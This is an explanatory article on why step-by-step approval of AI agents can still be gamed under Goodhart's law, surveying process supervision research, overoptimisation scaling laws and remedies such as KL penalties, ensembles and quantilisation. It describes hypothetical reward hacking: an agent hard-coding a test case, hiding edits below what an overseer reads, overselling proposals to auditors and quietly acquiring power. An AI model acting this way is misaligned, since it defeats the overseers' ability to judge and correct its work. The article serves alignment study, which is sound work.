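# Why step-by-step approval can still be gamed: Goodhart's law in long-horizon AI agents

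## What is step-by-step approval, and why was it expected to be safer?

Step-by-step approval is a way of training an AI agent, a system that carries out a task through many actions in a row. An overseer, either a person or another model, scores each action, and training makes high-scoring actions more common. The usual alternative is to score the result once the task is over. Between about 2014 and 2023, several AI safety researchers came to prefer approval. They expected training on results to produce harmful shortcuts to good-looking results, and they expected an overseer who judged every action to reject those shortcuts. But the overseer's score only stands in for what the overseer wants. According to Goodhart's law, an adage from monetary economics, such stand-ins tend to fail once someone optimises them.

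### Reinforcement learning in brief

Both approaches train the agent with reinforcement learning, in which an agent acts, receives numerical rewards, and learns to collect more of them. *Part 1* of OpenAI's introductory course on the subject describes a loop. The agent observes its surroundings, perhaps incompletely, and picks an action, then the surroundings change and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that picks an action in each situation. In an agent built on a language model, the model is the policy. A step is one action or message, and it ends when the agent receives a reward or a response it can react to. A trajectory is the whole sequence of situations and steps in one attempt at a task.

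Training does not aim at any single reward. It aims at the return, which is the sum of rewards over the trajectory. Designers often shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, so that the return counted from step t onward is

G_t = r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + γ²·r_{t+2} + …

Suppose an agent takes three steps and earns rewards of 0, 0 and 1. With γ at 0.9, the return is 0.81 from the first step, 0.9 from the second and 1 from the third. In *Spinning Up by OpenAI*, the key idea of policy gradient methods, a common family of algorithms, is to make actions that led to a higher return more likely and the others less likely. So the first step becomes more likely even though it earned nothing itself. An agent can learn this way to read the manual before touching the machine, or to set up a trick at step one that earns a reward at step three. If γ is 0, the return from the first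 step is 0, so the later reward does not make that step more likely. Training that credits a step only with its own immediate reward is called myopic optimisation.

### Goodhart's law, proxies and reward hacking

The British economist Charles Goodhart coined his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975. It holds that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls what prompted it. To control inflation, each central bank targeted the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many such relationships between money and income had broken down, and the breakdown looked worst for the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart meant the remark as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper theory.

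The best-known version of Goodhart's law is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Goodhart credits that wording to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, whose 1997 paper *‘Improving ratings’* dealt with audit in British universities. Her wording makes a stronger claim than his. *goodhart as epistemologist* points out that a Bank of England economist could hardly have opposed targets in general. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives a description closer to what applies to AI, in which a metric helps to improve a system for a while, and then people optimize it until further optimization is useless or harmful.

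A proxy is a measurable quantity that designers optimise in place of the thing they want. Every reward in reinforcement learning is a proxy, since someone has to either write it down or give it by clicking a button. Reward hacking is behaviour that earns a high reward in a way the designer would reject if they understood it.

### One coding agent, two kinds of reward

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a shop's billing program that charges some customers twice. One of the shop's automatic tests fails because of the bug. Under an outcome reward, the tests run once the agent declares the job finished, and the agent receives 1 if they all pass and 0 otherwise. It can earn the 1 by repairing the faulty loop, or by reading the failing test, noting which customer the test uses, and adding a line that returns the right bill for that customer alone. Since the return is also credited to earlier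 steps, training strengthens every step in the dishonest trajectory, including opening the test file, which looks harmless on its own.

Under step-by-step approval, the overseer sees the steps one at a time: open the billing module, search for the code that writes invoices, add a special case for customer 1042. The overseer gives each step a score, say between 0 and 1. The special case gets a low score, so training makes it rarer, whether or not the tests would have passed. This score is the approval signal, which much of the literature calls a process reward. A model that learns to produce such scores is a process reward model.

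When steps are scored separately, the designer still has to choose how to use the scores in training. The designer can add them up into a return, so that a high score at step nine also reinforces the action at step two, or credit each step with only its own score. Only the first method can reinforce an action because it raised later scores, even if the overseer and the scores are the same in both.

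The term "process-based" may also be misleading. In *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*, Steven Byrnes considers an AI asked to find a cheaper way of making lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distance. The AI thinks for a while, prints a proposed step, carries it out, and then repeats the cycle. Advocates see the printouts as a process open to inspection, but Byrnes objects that each printout is itself the outcome of hidden computation, so calling the arrangement process-based is "almost a shell game". He distinguishes the plan to score the printouts from the hope that they describe everything relevant that is going on.

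He is right, and his point applies to every version of the proposal. When the billing agent prints "search for the code that writes invoices", the overseer approves a line of text that a quite different computation could also have produced. Approval is still a measure of an outcome, though an immediate one. Step-by-step approval changes where the measuring happens and how much the agent can do in the world beforehand. The advocates have a decent argument that this change matters a lot.

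### The case for approval

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the idea in December 2014 using an example with a human overseer, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called such an agent approval-directed and contrasted it with a goal-directed agent, which picks whatever action it expects to bring about a specified result.

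Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to Arthur and Arthur expects it to look good to Hugh, so the weaker judge of the two limits the quality of the decisions. In chess, Arthur plays the moves that Hugh would think good, even when it could have found better ones. Christiano accepted this limit as a starting point. He proposed starting with simple agents and simple overseers and strengthening both together, with each overseer approving the change to a more capable successor. The approach is attractive because Hugh only needs to judge the next action, whereas someone who gives a machine a goal has to correctly describe, in advance, every future the machine might bring about.

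Christiano hoped this approach would fail gracefully. A capable agent with a slightly wrong goal would pursue it hard and might well conceal the error, since a correction would get in its way. But if Hugh was apathetic one week and rated actions superficially, Arthur would just do lacklustre work. Christiano thought Hugh would soon notice, unless Hugh had approved of actions that concealed the mistake. He considered that exception unlikely, but it seems more likely after long training to produce whatever Hugh approves of.

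Christiano also saw that much depends on how Hugh uses the rating scale. Suppose Arthur is deciding whether to drive across a bridge. Arthur puts the chance of collapse at 1% and believes that Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. If Hugh gives 1 to the best available action and 0 to everything else, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and turning back has one of 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Hugh has not misjudged any action, but his ratings don't show how much worse a death is than a detour, so an agent that maximises the rating ignores that difference.

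Arthur might predict Hugh's ratings in a goal-directed way, searching for actions that Hugh overrates because he misunderstands them. Christiano proposed making approval internal, so that Arthur would perform a calculation only because Hugh would rate performing it highly. Arthur would then not search for Hugh's errors, because Hugh would not approve of the search. But no program can consult Hugh before every basic operation, such as moving a number from one register to another, so Christiano let the most basic steps follow simple heuristics that someone had chosen for good reason.

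Ordinary reinforcement learning does not achieve this, because training on approval scores strengthens whatever computation led to the well-rated action, including one that searches for Hugh's blind spots. In 2014 Christiano doubted that a search that treats candidate agents as black boxes could produce approval-directed ones. He later thought it probably could, and made it his priority either to handle that setting or to understand exactly what prevented it.

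Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun, then at the research organisation Ought, gave the approach its slogan, "supervise process, not outcomes", in 2022. They placed AI systems on a spectrum. Near the outcome end is MuZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi. One of its components looks like a model of the game world, but training tunes all the components jointly for reward, so that component need not represent the game in a way a person could understand. Near the process end are systems whose parts do pieces of work that people understand. Their example was a literature review on whether iron supplements would help a particular person. Nobody can easily check such an answer against the facts, and a reader who trusts it does so because of how the reviewer reached it.

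Stuhlmüller and Byun argued that step-by-step approval would be useful as well as safer. For long-range work such as research or policy, outcome data are expensive or impossible to get. If people can break the work into short pieces that make sense on their own, they can demonstrate and judge each piece without waiting for the result. On safety, they observed that nobody knows how to specify an objective like "cause no side effects we would dislike if we understood them", so outcome training uses proxies that do not fully separate what seems good from what is good. A sufficiently capable system will eventually raise its evaluations by compromising sensors or corrupting institutions, if that is easier. People might avoid this failure if they understood each component's role and had built it to fill that role, an approach the two writers described as safety by construction. Stuhlmüller and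 Byun acknowledged that commercial pressure favored outcome training, because training a whole system on one final metric almost always improves that metric. Computer vision and language processing had already moved in that direction.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, used the same phrase to mean something rather different, which Byrnes worked out in a 7,000-word comment thread. In Byrnes's reconstruction, the agent thinks in isolation, with no live internet connection and nobody to talk to, though it may use a stored copy of the web. It can think for hours, and humans don't have to be able to follow its thinking. It then proposes a step that it cannot carry out itself, such as sending a particular email or typing a particular command on a server. In a small fraction of cases, the trainers pause the process and judge how reasonable the proposal looks, without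 executing it. Their verdict then adjusts the model, but only for what it did since the previous step ended. In the remaining cases, a simple script executes the step, and the agent goes back to thinking with the results. No training update therefore spans a period in which the agent's actions had real consequences.

The scheme is meant to prevent a particular feedback loop. An agent seeks a little power unnoticed, for instance by acquiring money, influence or computing capacity that it was not meant to have. This helps it do its task better, so training strengthens the behaviour, which grows bolder and harder to see over many rounds. Karnofsky's rules block this loop because later results do not affect an earlier step's score. If the billing agent gives itself administrator rights at step three, it gets no extra credit for that step when the rights improve its results at step twenty. Nor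 does the agent score higher for a manipulative email that succeeds, because the auditors score the email before anyone receives it.

Byrnes grants that the scheme deals with this problem, but says it still trains the agent to propose steps that look better than they are and to talk the auditors into high scores, with explanations that may become disinformation wherever the auditors cannot check. Karnofsky replies that an inclination to oversell one's proposals is not the kind that leads to a catastrophe, and Byrnes more or less accepts this. They disagree about an agent that picks up a goal of its own during training, behaves well throughout, and later acts on that goal. Karnofsky thinks this is noticeably less likely than the problem his scheme removes. Byrnes still thinks it is a massive problem, because training the agent to think unsupervised for hours in pursuit of a good audit would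 reward planning, invention and a close understanding of the auditors. He also expects the scheme to make the agent much less capable.

### The first experiments

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback experimentally in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They describe it as the first comprehensive comparison on a language task. The DeepMind team used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems with worked solutions. The model wrote its reasoning line by line. Each line counted as a step, and the last one gave the answer.

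Their most outcome-based model was trained using only final answers, apart from five worked examples in its prompt. It generated 96 solutions to each problem, discarded those with a wrong answer, and trained on the rest. Their most process-based model was trained to imitate the human-written solutions. They also trained two reward models. For the process reward model, annotators marked the first major mistake in each of 1,560 model-written solutions, which yielded 9,856 step labels. The outcome reward model learned to predict whether a solution would end in the right answer. When they used the process reward model for reinforcement learning, they treated each step as a separate episode. The model being trained proposed 96 candidates for the next line, and they kept the one with the highest score and continued the solution from there.

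The researchers counted wrong final answers. Among solutions with a right answer, they also counted those whose reasoning contained a mistake.

| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong final answer | Flawed reasoning behind a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers only | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
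| Human solutions | Outcome reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Process reward model | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on the outcome reward model | Outcome reward model | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Human solutions, then reinforcement learning on the process reward model | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% |

The kind of feedback hardly affected how often the model got the answer right, but it did affect whether the reasoning behind a right answer was sound. For example, one model trained on final answers correctly concluded that a man uses 12 face masks in two days, but its reasoning included the statement that there are "2 days in a day". The differences among the last few rows mean little, because disagreement among the annotators alone could put the bottom two figures for flawed reasoning anywhere from near zero to about 7%.

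So direct step approval did not beat a judge that had learned from outcomes. Uesato and colleagues found that their outcome reward model's predictions matched the human step labels 85% of the time, but matched its own training labels only 77% of the time. They suggest that it had learned to spot bad steps, probably because that was easier than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where bad reasoning seldom reaches a right answer. In other domains, bad behaviour can improve the measured outcome, as when manipulating users raises their reported satisfaction.

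For the same reason, the experiment could not test the safety claim. A model solving a word problem has nothing to tamper with. The paper instead supports the claim with a hypothetical assistant that serves the same users repeatedly. If training maximises the users' total satisfaction, the assistant may shift their preferences towards ones that are easier to satisfy. If users rate each action separately, the assistant may still shift their preferences, but the shift does not change the reward for the action that caused it, so training gives the assistant no incentive to cause it. The paper recommends outcome feedback where a reliable and complete measure of success exists, and process feedback elsewhere.

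Six months later, a team at OpenAI got a clearer result on harder problems. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used models from the GPT-4 family and the MATH dataset of competition-style questions. They paid people to label about 800,000 steps, in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, as positive, negative or neutral. They then trained a process reward model on these labels, which scored each solution by multiplying its estimated probabilities that each step was correct. When it picked the best of 1,860 candidate solutions per problem, its choice was right on 78.2% of 500 test problems. It beat both an outcome reward model and a majority vote, and the gap widened as the number of candidates grew. On recent exam questions in physics, chemistry, calculus and competition mathematics, its choices were right on 72.9%, against 63.8% for the outcome model and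 61.3% for the vote.

The two judges were trained on different data, so the team repeated the comparison on small models with matched data, with the large process reward model providing the labels instead of humans. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size. The researchers think this is because a step label shows where a solution went wrong, not just that the final answer was wrong. They attribute the tie in the earlier study to its smaller number of step labels.

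Lightman and colleagues called process supervision "inherently safer" because it rewards reasoning that people endorse and does not rely on outcomes as a proxy for good behaviour. Since it also gave better results, they said it had a negative alignment tax, meaning that the safer method improves performance instead of reducing it. Their experiments support only the claim about performance. Picking the best of 1,860 candidate solutions does put some pressure on the reward model that scores them, and the process reward model held up well. On the easiest problems, the outcome reward model's choices got slightly worse as the number of candidates grew, while the process reward model's did not. But the model that wrote the solutions was never trained on the reward model's scores, so it had not learned to produce solutions that would score well.

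### Where the step labels come from now

Few projects can afford 800,000 human labels, and later work has mostly found substitutes. The formal definition has stayed simple. In *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024), an outcome reward model takes a question q and a full solution x and gives the probability that the final answer is correct. A process reward model takes the question and the steps so far and gives the probability that the next step is correct:

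p_t = PRM([q, x_{1:t−1}], x_t)

The labels that teach the model this probability now come from different sources. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes the main substitute, in which a language model continues from a given step many times and the step is judged by how often the continuations end correctly. *LeanPRM* itself takes its labels from the proof-checking language Lean and uses them to train a judge that reads only ordinary prose. Other projects get their labels from a stronger model. In *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026), Gemini 3 Pro is given the correct final answer and labels each step as valid or not, and a much smaller model learns to reproduce the labels. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that process reward models typically fail on problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

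In mathematics, a step is usually right or wrong, but *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that the correctness of a single action by an agent is not clear-cut, and that a process reward model has to estimate it from eventual outcomes. The paper also says that any learned judge of steps can be gamed, and it proposes fixed, programmed checks on each step instead.

A label that comes from eventual outcomes is an approval signal in form only. If the special case for customer 1042 passes the tests, continuations that use it count as successes, and the step of looking up the customer's number in the test file gets a good label because it led to the special case. Approval was originally expected to be safer because a person who understood the work would refuse such a step, but no one is in a position to refuse it when the labels come from outcomes.

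### What the case assumes

Even with a careful human overseer, the argument needs three assumptions.

Step-by-step approval depends on the overseer judging each step correctly. The people who labelled steps for Lightman and colleagues qualified by matching the researchers' labels at least 75% of the time, and the judge model trained on their labels also made mistakes. In one problem, Alice moves a random ball from her bag to Bob's, and Bob then moves a random ball back. The solution says there are five ways for them to exchange the same colour, since there are five colours. The judge accepted this plausible step, but it is wrong because Bob has two balls of that colour by the time he chooses. Any model may occasionally produce a plausible wrong step by mistake, but training a model to win the judge's approval gives it an incentive to produce more of them.

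The argument also assumes that good steps add up to a good whole. Christiano wrote that if Hugh is coherent, steps that Hugh rates highly lead to overall behaviour that Hugh would approve of. In a proof, this nearly follows from logic, since valid steps cannot lead from true premises to a false conclusion. But even in mathematics, a series of acceptable steps can fail to make progress. In the first phase of the OpenAI labelling, solutions grew one accepted step at a time, and they often got stuck in long runs of neutral steps that "said reasonable things" and got almost nowhere. An agent's work has no counterpart to logical validity, so steps that look fine individually can add up to a bad result. Granting a colleague access to a folder may be routine, and so may copying customer records into that folder a day later, but together these steps give the colleague access to the records.

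The agent must also be unable to influence the judging. If each step is credited only with its own score, as Uesato and colleagues argue, training doesn't reinforce an action because it made the overseer more likely to approve later ones. The isolation Karnofsky describes keeps the agent away from the auditors while it thinks. Neither measure stops the agent from influencing the auditors through the proposal itself, which the agent writes and the auditors must read to score.

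## How does optimisation pull an approval score away from what it measures?

An overseer who scores an agent's steps will rate some too high and others too low. If nobody trained on the scores, these errors would roughly cancel. But training makes high-scoring steps more common, whether they score high because they are good or because the overseer overrated them. Harder training therefore produces more of both. Whether the work improves on balance depends on the kind of errors the overseer makes.

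### Four variants of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. In the regressional one, the metric equals the goal plus some noise. Suppose the billing agent proposes several edits, and a hurried overseer scores some a little too high and others a little too low. The edit with the highest score is probably good, but the overseer probably also overrated it. Any metric that isn't exact has this problem.

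Extremal Goodhart occurs when selection pushes into a region where the old relationship between metric and goal no longer holds. An overseer may have learned from ordinary work that edits with more explanatory comments are more careful. That may hold for two or five comments, but an agent under heavy training may add forty lines of comments to a one-line change, a case outside the overseer's experience. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems about agents that are part of the world they act in, compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. Extremal failures are harder to anticipate than regressional ones because behaviour changes sharply as the system scales up.

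Selection alone can produce both of these effects, but causal Goodhart requires someone to intervene. For example, careful programmers tend to mention the customer's complaint in their notes, so an overseer learns to approve steps that mention one. The developer then instructs the agent to mention a complaint at every step. Approval rises but the code doesn't improve, because mentioning a complaint is a by-product of care and doesn't make the agent more careful.

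In the adversarial variant, another party with different goals exploits the metric. An agent might work out that the overseer reads only the first screen of each edit, and put the special case for customer 1042 further down. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish cases where the agent already has a different goal from cases where the incentive itself causes the problem, which they call cobra effects. The name comes from a story about colonial India, in which the authorities paid for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect the money. Training on approval is closer to the cobra case, because the score itself is the incentive. The agent doesn't need to work out what the overseer reads, because if edits with the bad part at the bottom happen to score well, training makes them more common.

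### Choosing the best of sixteen

In the regressional case, let V be the true value of a candidate step and X the overseer's error, so that the approval score is U = V + X. Suppose V and X are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The variances add, so the score has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of about 1.41.

The agent proposes 16 candidates and training reinforces the one with the highest score. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41, or about 2.5. A formula in Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, gives the share of this that is real:

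E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X))

With equal variances the share is one half. The chosen step is worth 1.25 on average, and the other 1.25 is the overseer's error.

Over a task of 20 steps, the scores add up to about 50 and the true value to about 25, an overstatement of about 25. Without selection, the 20 errors would mostly cancel, and their total would usually be within about 5 of zero. Selection makes the average error positive at every step, so the errors accumulate.

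*Embedded Agency* suggests that regressional Goodhart may be the easiest variant to beat, by using Bayes' rule. In this example, the rule halves every score, which gives a correct forecast of 25 for the whole task. But halving doesn't change which candidate ranks first, so the agent still takes the same steps. An overseer who made no errors would have picked steps worth 1.77 each, or 35 in total, and the correction recovers none of that difference of 10. The correction could change the choice only if the overseer judged some kinds of step more reliably than others, because the less reliable scores would then shrink more.

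Even so, the true value in this model always rises with the score, so choosing from 1,000 candidates is better than choosing from 16. Gao and colleagues point out that this kind of noise cannot explain why harder optimisation sometimes makes the work worse.

### When large errors are not rare enough

That result depends on the shape of the error distribution. Normal errors have light tails, so very large ones hardly ever occur. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential, so that e^{tx} · P(X > x) goes to infinity for every t > 0.

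If the true value stays as before but the chance of an error above x is 1/x² for large x, one step in 100 has an error above 10, and one in 10,000 has an error above 100. The average true value is only about 0.1 among steps that score above 20, and about 0.02 among steps that score above 100. A score that high requires either a huge error or a huge true value, and huge errors are far more common, so the score carries almost no information about the work.

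*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves the general result for error that is independent of the true value. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, the average true value of steps that score above a threshold returns to the average of all steps as the threshold rises, so optimising as hard as possible is no better than not optimising. If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, that average instead grows without bound. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyses a similar model and shows that score and goal are negatively correlated among the top scores when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's.

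Whether the error is independent of the true value matters as much as how heavy its tails are. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which all errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality, yet strong selection still achieves nothing. The true value is normally distributed with standard deviation 1. The overseer judges very good and very bad steps exactly, but for middling steps, between −1 and 1, the error has a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores then go to middling steps with large positive errors, because an error of 6 on a middling step is much more likely than a step that is truly worth 6. A real overseer could easily be like this, accurate on obvious cases and erratic on the rest.

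Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two reward models, which are trained to score responses as people would. They examined the scores of tens of thousands of sequences and searched adversarially for sequences with extreme scores. The distributions looked mostly light-tailed. Overoptimisation still occurs with such models, so the researchers suspect that the errors depend on the true value.

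An overseer who scores steps between 0 and 1 rules out heavy tails, and Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded reward prevents their catastrophic case. But bounding the score also discards information. In their example, a stock-trading agent whose designer clips its rewards has no incentive to avoid huge losses. The same problem appears in Christiano's bridge example, where a detour and a death get the same low rating. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, describe this loss of information as compression. A valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score, in which case training does not favour the proof.

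### How rarely a proxy is safe to optimise

One might hope to avoid the statistics by designing a proxy that is incomplete but never misleading. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, define what that would require. Let J₁ and J₂ be the expected returns of a policy under two reward functions, one true and one proxy. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ such that

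J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

A proxy is hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the proxy while lowering the true return, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner values more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not, because omitting the kitchen never makes the proxy prefer a worse result.

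But a learned policy usually involves chance. Suppose one robot cleans only the attic, and only half the time, while another always cleans only the kitchen. The first robot scores 0.5 on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while the second scores 0 and is worth 1. The proxy that was safe without chance is now hackable, because the robot with the higher score is worth less to the owner.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy can be unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two reward functions rates all policies equally. This is because a policy's expected return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, and small changes to a policy can shift these frequencies in any available direction. If two such sums rank policies differently, some small shift raises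 one and lowers the other. The result also holds among nearly optimal policies, where small shifts remain possible. For a finite list of policies, however, there is always some non-trivial unhackable proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward.

This result is weaker than it sounds because it proves that a harmful change exists, not that training would find it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition arguably too strict, and it also counts harmless cases. For example, a dishwashing agent's proxy is hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but no one expects training to find that policy. The theorem does show that even a careful designer who leaves things out of an approval score can't be certain that raising it never does harm.

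### Why true reward rises and then falls

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) uses geometry to explain how training leads to such a harmful change. In a simplified example, the billing agent spends a share x of its steps repairing code, a share y writing reassuring notes, and the rest idle. The true reward is x, but the overseer likes notes and gives a score of x + 1.2y. The agent starts almost entirely idle.

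Training moves in the direction that raises the score fastest, which adds 1.2 notes for every repair added. Both the score and the true reward rise until no idle steps remain, when x (repairs) is about 0.45 and y (notes) is about 0.55. After that, the score can rise only if notes replace repairs. As they do, the score rises from 1.11 to 1.2 while the true reward falls from 0.45 to 0.

In the general case, each policy is a point whose coordinates give how often the policy takes each action in each situation. The possible points fill a solid with flat faces, and each reward function is a direction in that space. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, moving along the proxy from the interior raises both. When the path hits a face, it has to follow that face, and the best direction for the proxy there may lower the true reward. A later face can turn the path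 again. The larger the original angle, the more likely a harmful turn is.

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small artificial environments, such as grids and trees, with rewards for individual steps. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments.

The geometry also yields a rule for when to stop. Suppose the designer knows that the angle between the proxy R₁ and the true reward is at most θ. Training should stop as soon as

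(gain in proxy return) / (distance moved) < sin(θ) · ‖R₁‖

where ‖R₁‖ is the length of the proxy's direction, counting only directions in which policies can differ. In the example the angle is about 50 degrees and the threshold is 1.2. The first stretch earns 1.56 per unit of distance and the slide along the boundary only 0.14, so the rule stops training at the peak.

The rule prevented a fall in every experiment, but it is pessimistic and can stop training earlier than necessary. If the overseer had given notes 0.8 instead of 1.2, training would have continued replacing notes with repairs until x reached 1. The rule would still have stopped it at the boundary, with x at 0.56, because a designer who knows only the angle can't tell which way training will move from there. On average, early stopping lost between 10% and 44% of the true reward, depending on the environment. The rule is guaranteed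 to prevent a fall only if the true angle is no larger than the designer assumed.

### The measured curves

The best-known measurements of the rise and fall come from Gao and colleagues in 2022. Collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its preference labels, optimised language models against these smaller models, and compared the smaller models' "proxy" scores with the large model's "gold" scores.

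They measured optimisation by how far the policy π had moved from the starting policy π₀. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is small when π rarely does anything that would have been unusual for π₀:

KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) · log(π(a)/π₀(a))

With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold scores followed two formulas, one for picking the best of n responses and one for reinforcement learning:

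R_bon(d) = d · (α − β·d)

R_RL(d) = d · (α − β·log d)

The constants α and β depend on the judge and differ between the two methods. For best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. The researchers proposed the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. They link the shortfall in α to regressional Goodhart and most of β to extremal Goodhart. Larger judges and more training data reduced the decline.

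Work from 2026 supports the general shape and changes some of the conclusions. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive the early rise from a simple model of choosing among normally distributed options. They add a limit that Gao and colleagues had not identified. If a judge has learned from M comparisons, the best achievable gain grows roughly as

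√(min(log M, KL))

Extra optimisation helps only up to a KL divergence of about log M. Adding data is an inefficient remedy, because in the model, doubling the achievable gain requires raising M to the fourth power. The experiments, which used up to 300,000 comparisons from a 70-billion-parameter gold judge, clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. They distinguish √(log M) growth from log M growth less clearly, and not at all for the smallest judge. The researchers selected or reweighted existing responses and did not train a policy.

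Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that two judges with equal error on held-out data would withstand optimisation equally well. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing and found that a judge's accuracy on fixed data is a poor guide to how well it withstands optimisation. Judges that reasoned before giving a verdict agreed with the gold judge on human-written stories more often than judges that answered at once, but the judges that answered at once produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons.

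In one run, training raised a reasoning judge's accuracy from 60% to 83%. The policy trained on its verdicts climbed to a gold rating of 803 and then fell to 501. At that point, a policy trained with the earlier, 60%-accurate version of the judge was rated 542. The study shows that high accuracy is no evidence that a judge is safe to optimise. It leaves open whether reasoning makes a judge worse, because the researchers also trained the two kinds of judge differently, and a follow-up with another gold judge was inconclusive.

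Gao and colleagues also said that the models in their 2022 study were too weak to manipulate a judge deliberately, and warned that their curves might no longer hold once models could. That limit matters more now. Wang and colleagues' 2026 survey lists manipulating the judge, and tampering with the tests and tools that supply its evidence, among the main types of reward hacking.

### What the general remedies assume

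Many training schemes already penalise drift from the starting policy by subtracting a multiple of the KL divergence from the expected score, on the theory that the judge is most reliable near behaviour it has seen before. Kwa and colleagues prove that this works if errors are light-tailed and independent of true value. With heavy-tailed errors it can fail completely, because the policy can raise its average score by very rarely taking a vastly overrated action. With the 1/x² errors from earlier, a policy that gets an error above 1,000 one time in 1,000 raises its average score by more than 1, with a KL divergence of about 0.006. A policy that gets an error above a million one time in a million also raises its average score by more than 1, with a KL divergence of about 0.00001. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, where a policy's gold score depended only on how far it had drifted, the penalty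 had the same effect as stopping early.

Over a long task, the drift also adds up across steps. Choosing the best of 16 has a KL divergence of about 1.8, so doing it at each of 20 steps gives a total of about 37. Reaching that total by choosing the best whole trajectory would take more than 20 quadrillion trajectories. A limit on total divergence that seems loose for a single response may therefore be very tight for an agent, and a limit on each step may allow a lot of drift overall.

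To stop training early, developers need some idea of where true quality peaks, and they can't get that from the proxy score or the judge's accuracy. They can use Karwowski and colleagues' rule if they have a bound on the angle between the proxy and true rewards. Otherwise, someone has to check the true quality of the work during training. There is a good theoretical case for moderation, though the right amount is hard to find in practice. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable AI with a fixed goal about outcomes tends to produce a catastrophe, and that limiting its capabilities by the right amount avoids this and still gives valuable results.

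An ensemble replaces one judge with several and uses their average or lowest score. Aouad and colleagues note that earlier work found this can reduce overoptimisation. Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, whose 2023 paper they cite, write in its subtitle that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". The method relies on the judges making different mistakes. If four judges all overrate edits with many comments, their average does too. When errors are heavy-tailed, a single enormous error can also dominate the average. Using the lowest score is safer in that case, because a step's score is inflated only if every judge overrates it.

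In quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, the agent samples at random from the top-scoring fraction of actions instead of always taking the highest-scoring one. The table applies quantilisation and ensembles to the best-of-16 example, assuming normally distributed errors throughout.

| How the step is chosen from 16 candidates | Average score | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score from one judge | 2.50 | 1.25 |
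| Highest average of four judges with independent errors | 1.97 | 1.58 |
| Highest average of four judges who share half their error variance | 2.25 | 1.39 |
| Random choice among the top four from one judge | 1.70 | 0.85 |

Quantilisation does worst here because it is designed to guard against rare, extreme errors, and these errors are well behaved. Suppose one candidate in a million is a disaster that the judge rates as superb. An agent that searches all possible actions for the highest score is certain to pick a disaster. One that takes the best of 16 candidates picks one at most 16 times in a million, and one that samples from the top four of 16 does so at most 4 times in a million. This bound holds however badly the judge errs, as long as the starting policy rarely proposes disasters.

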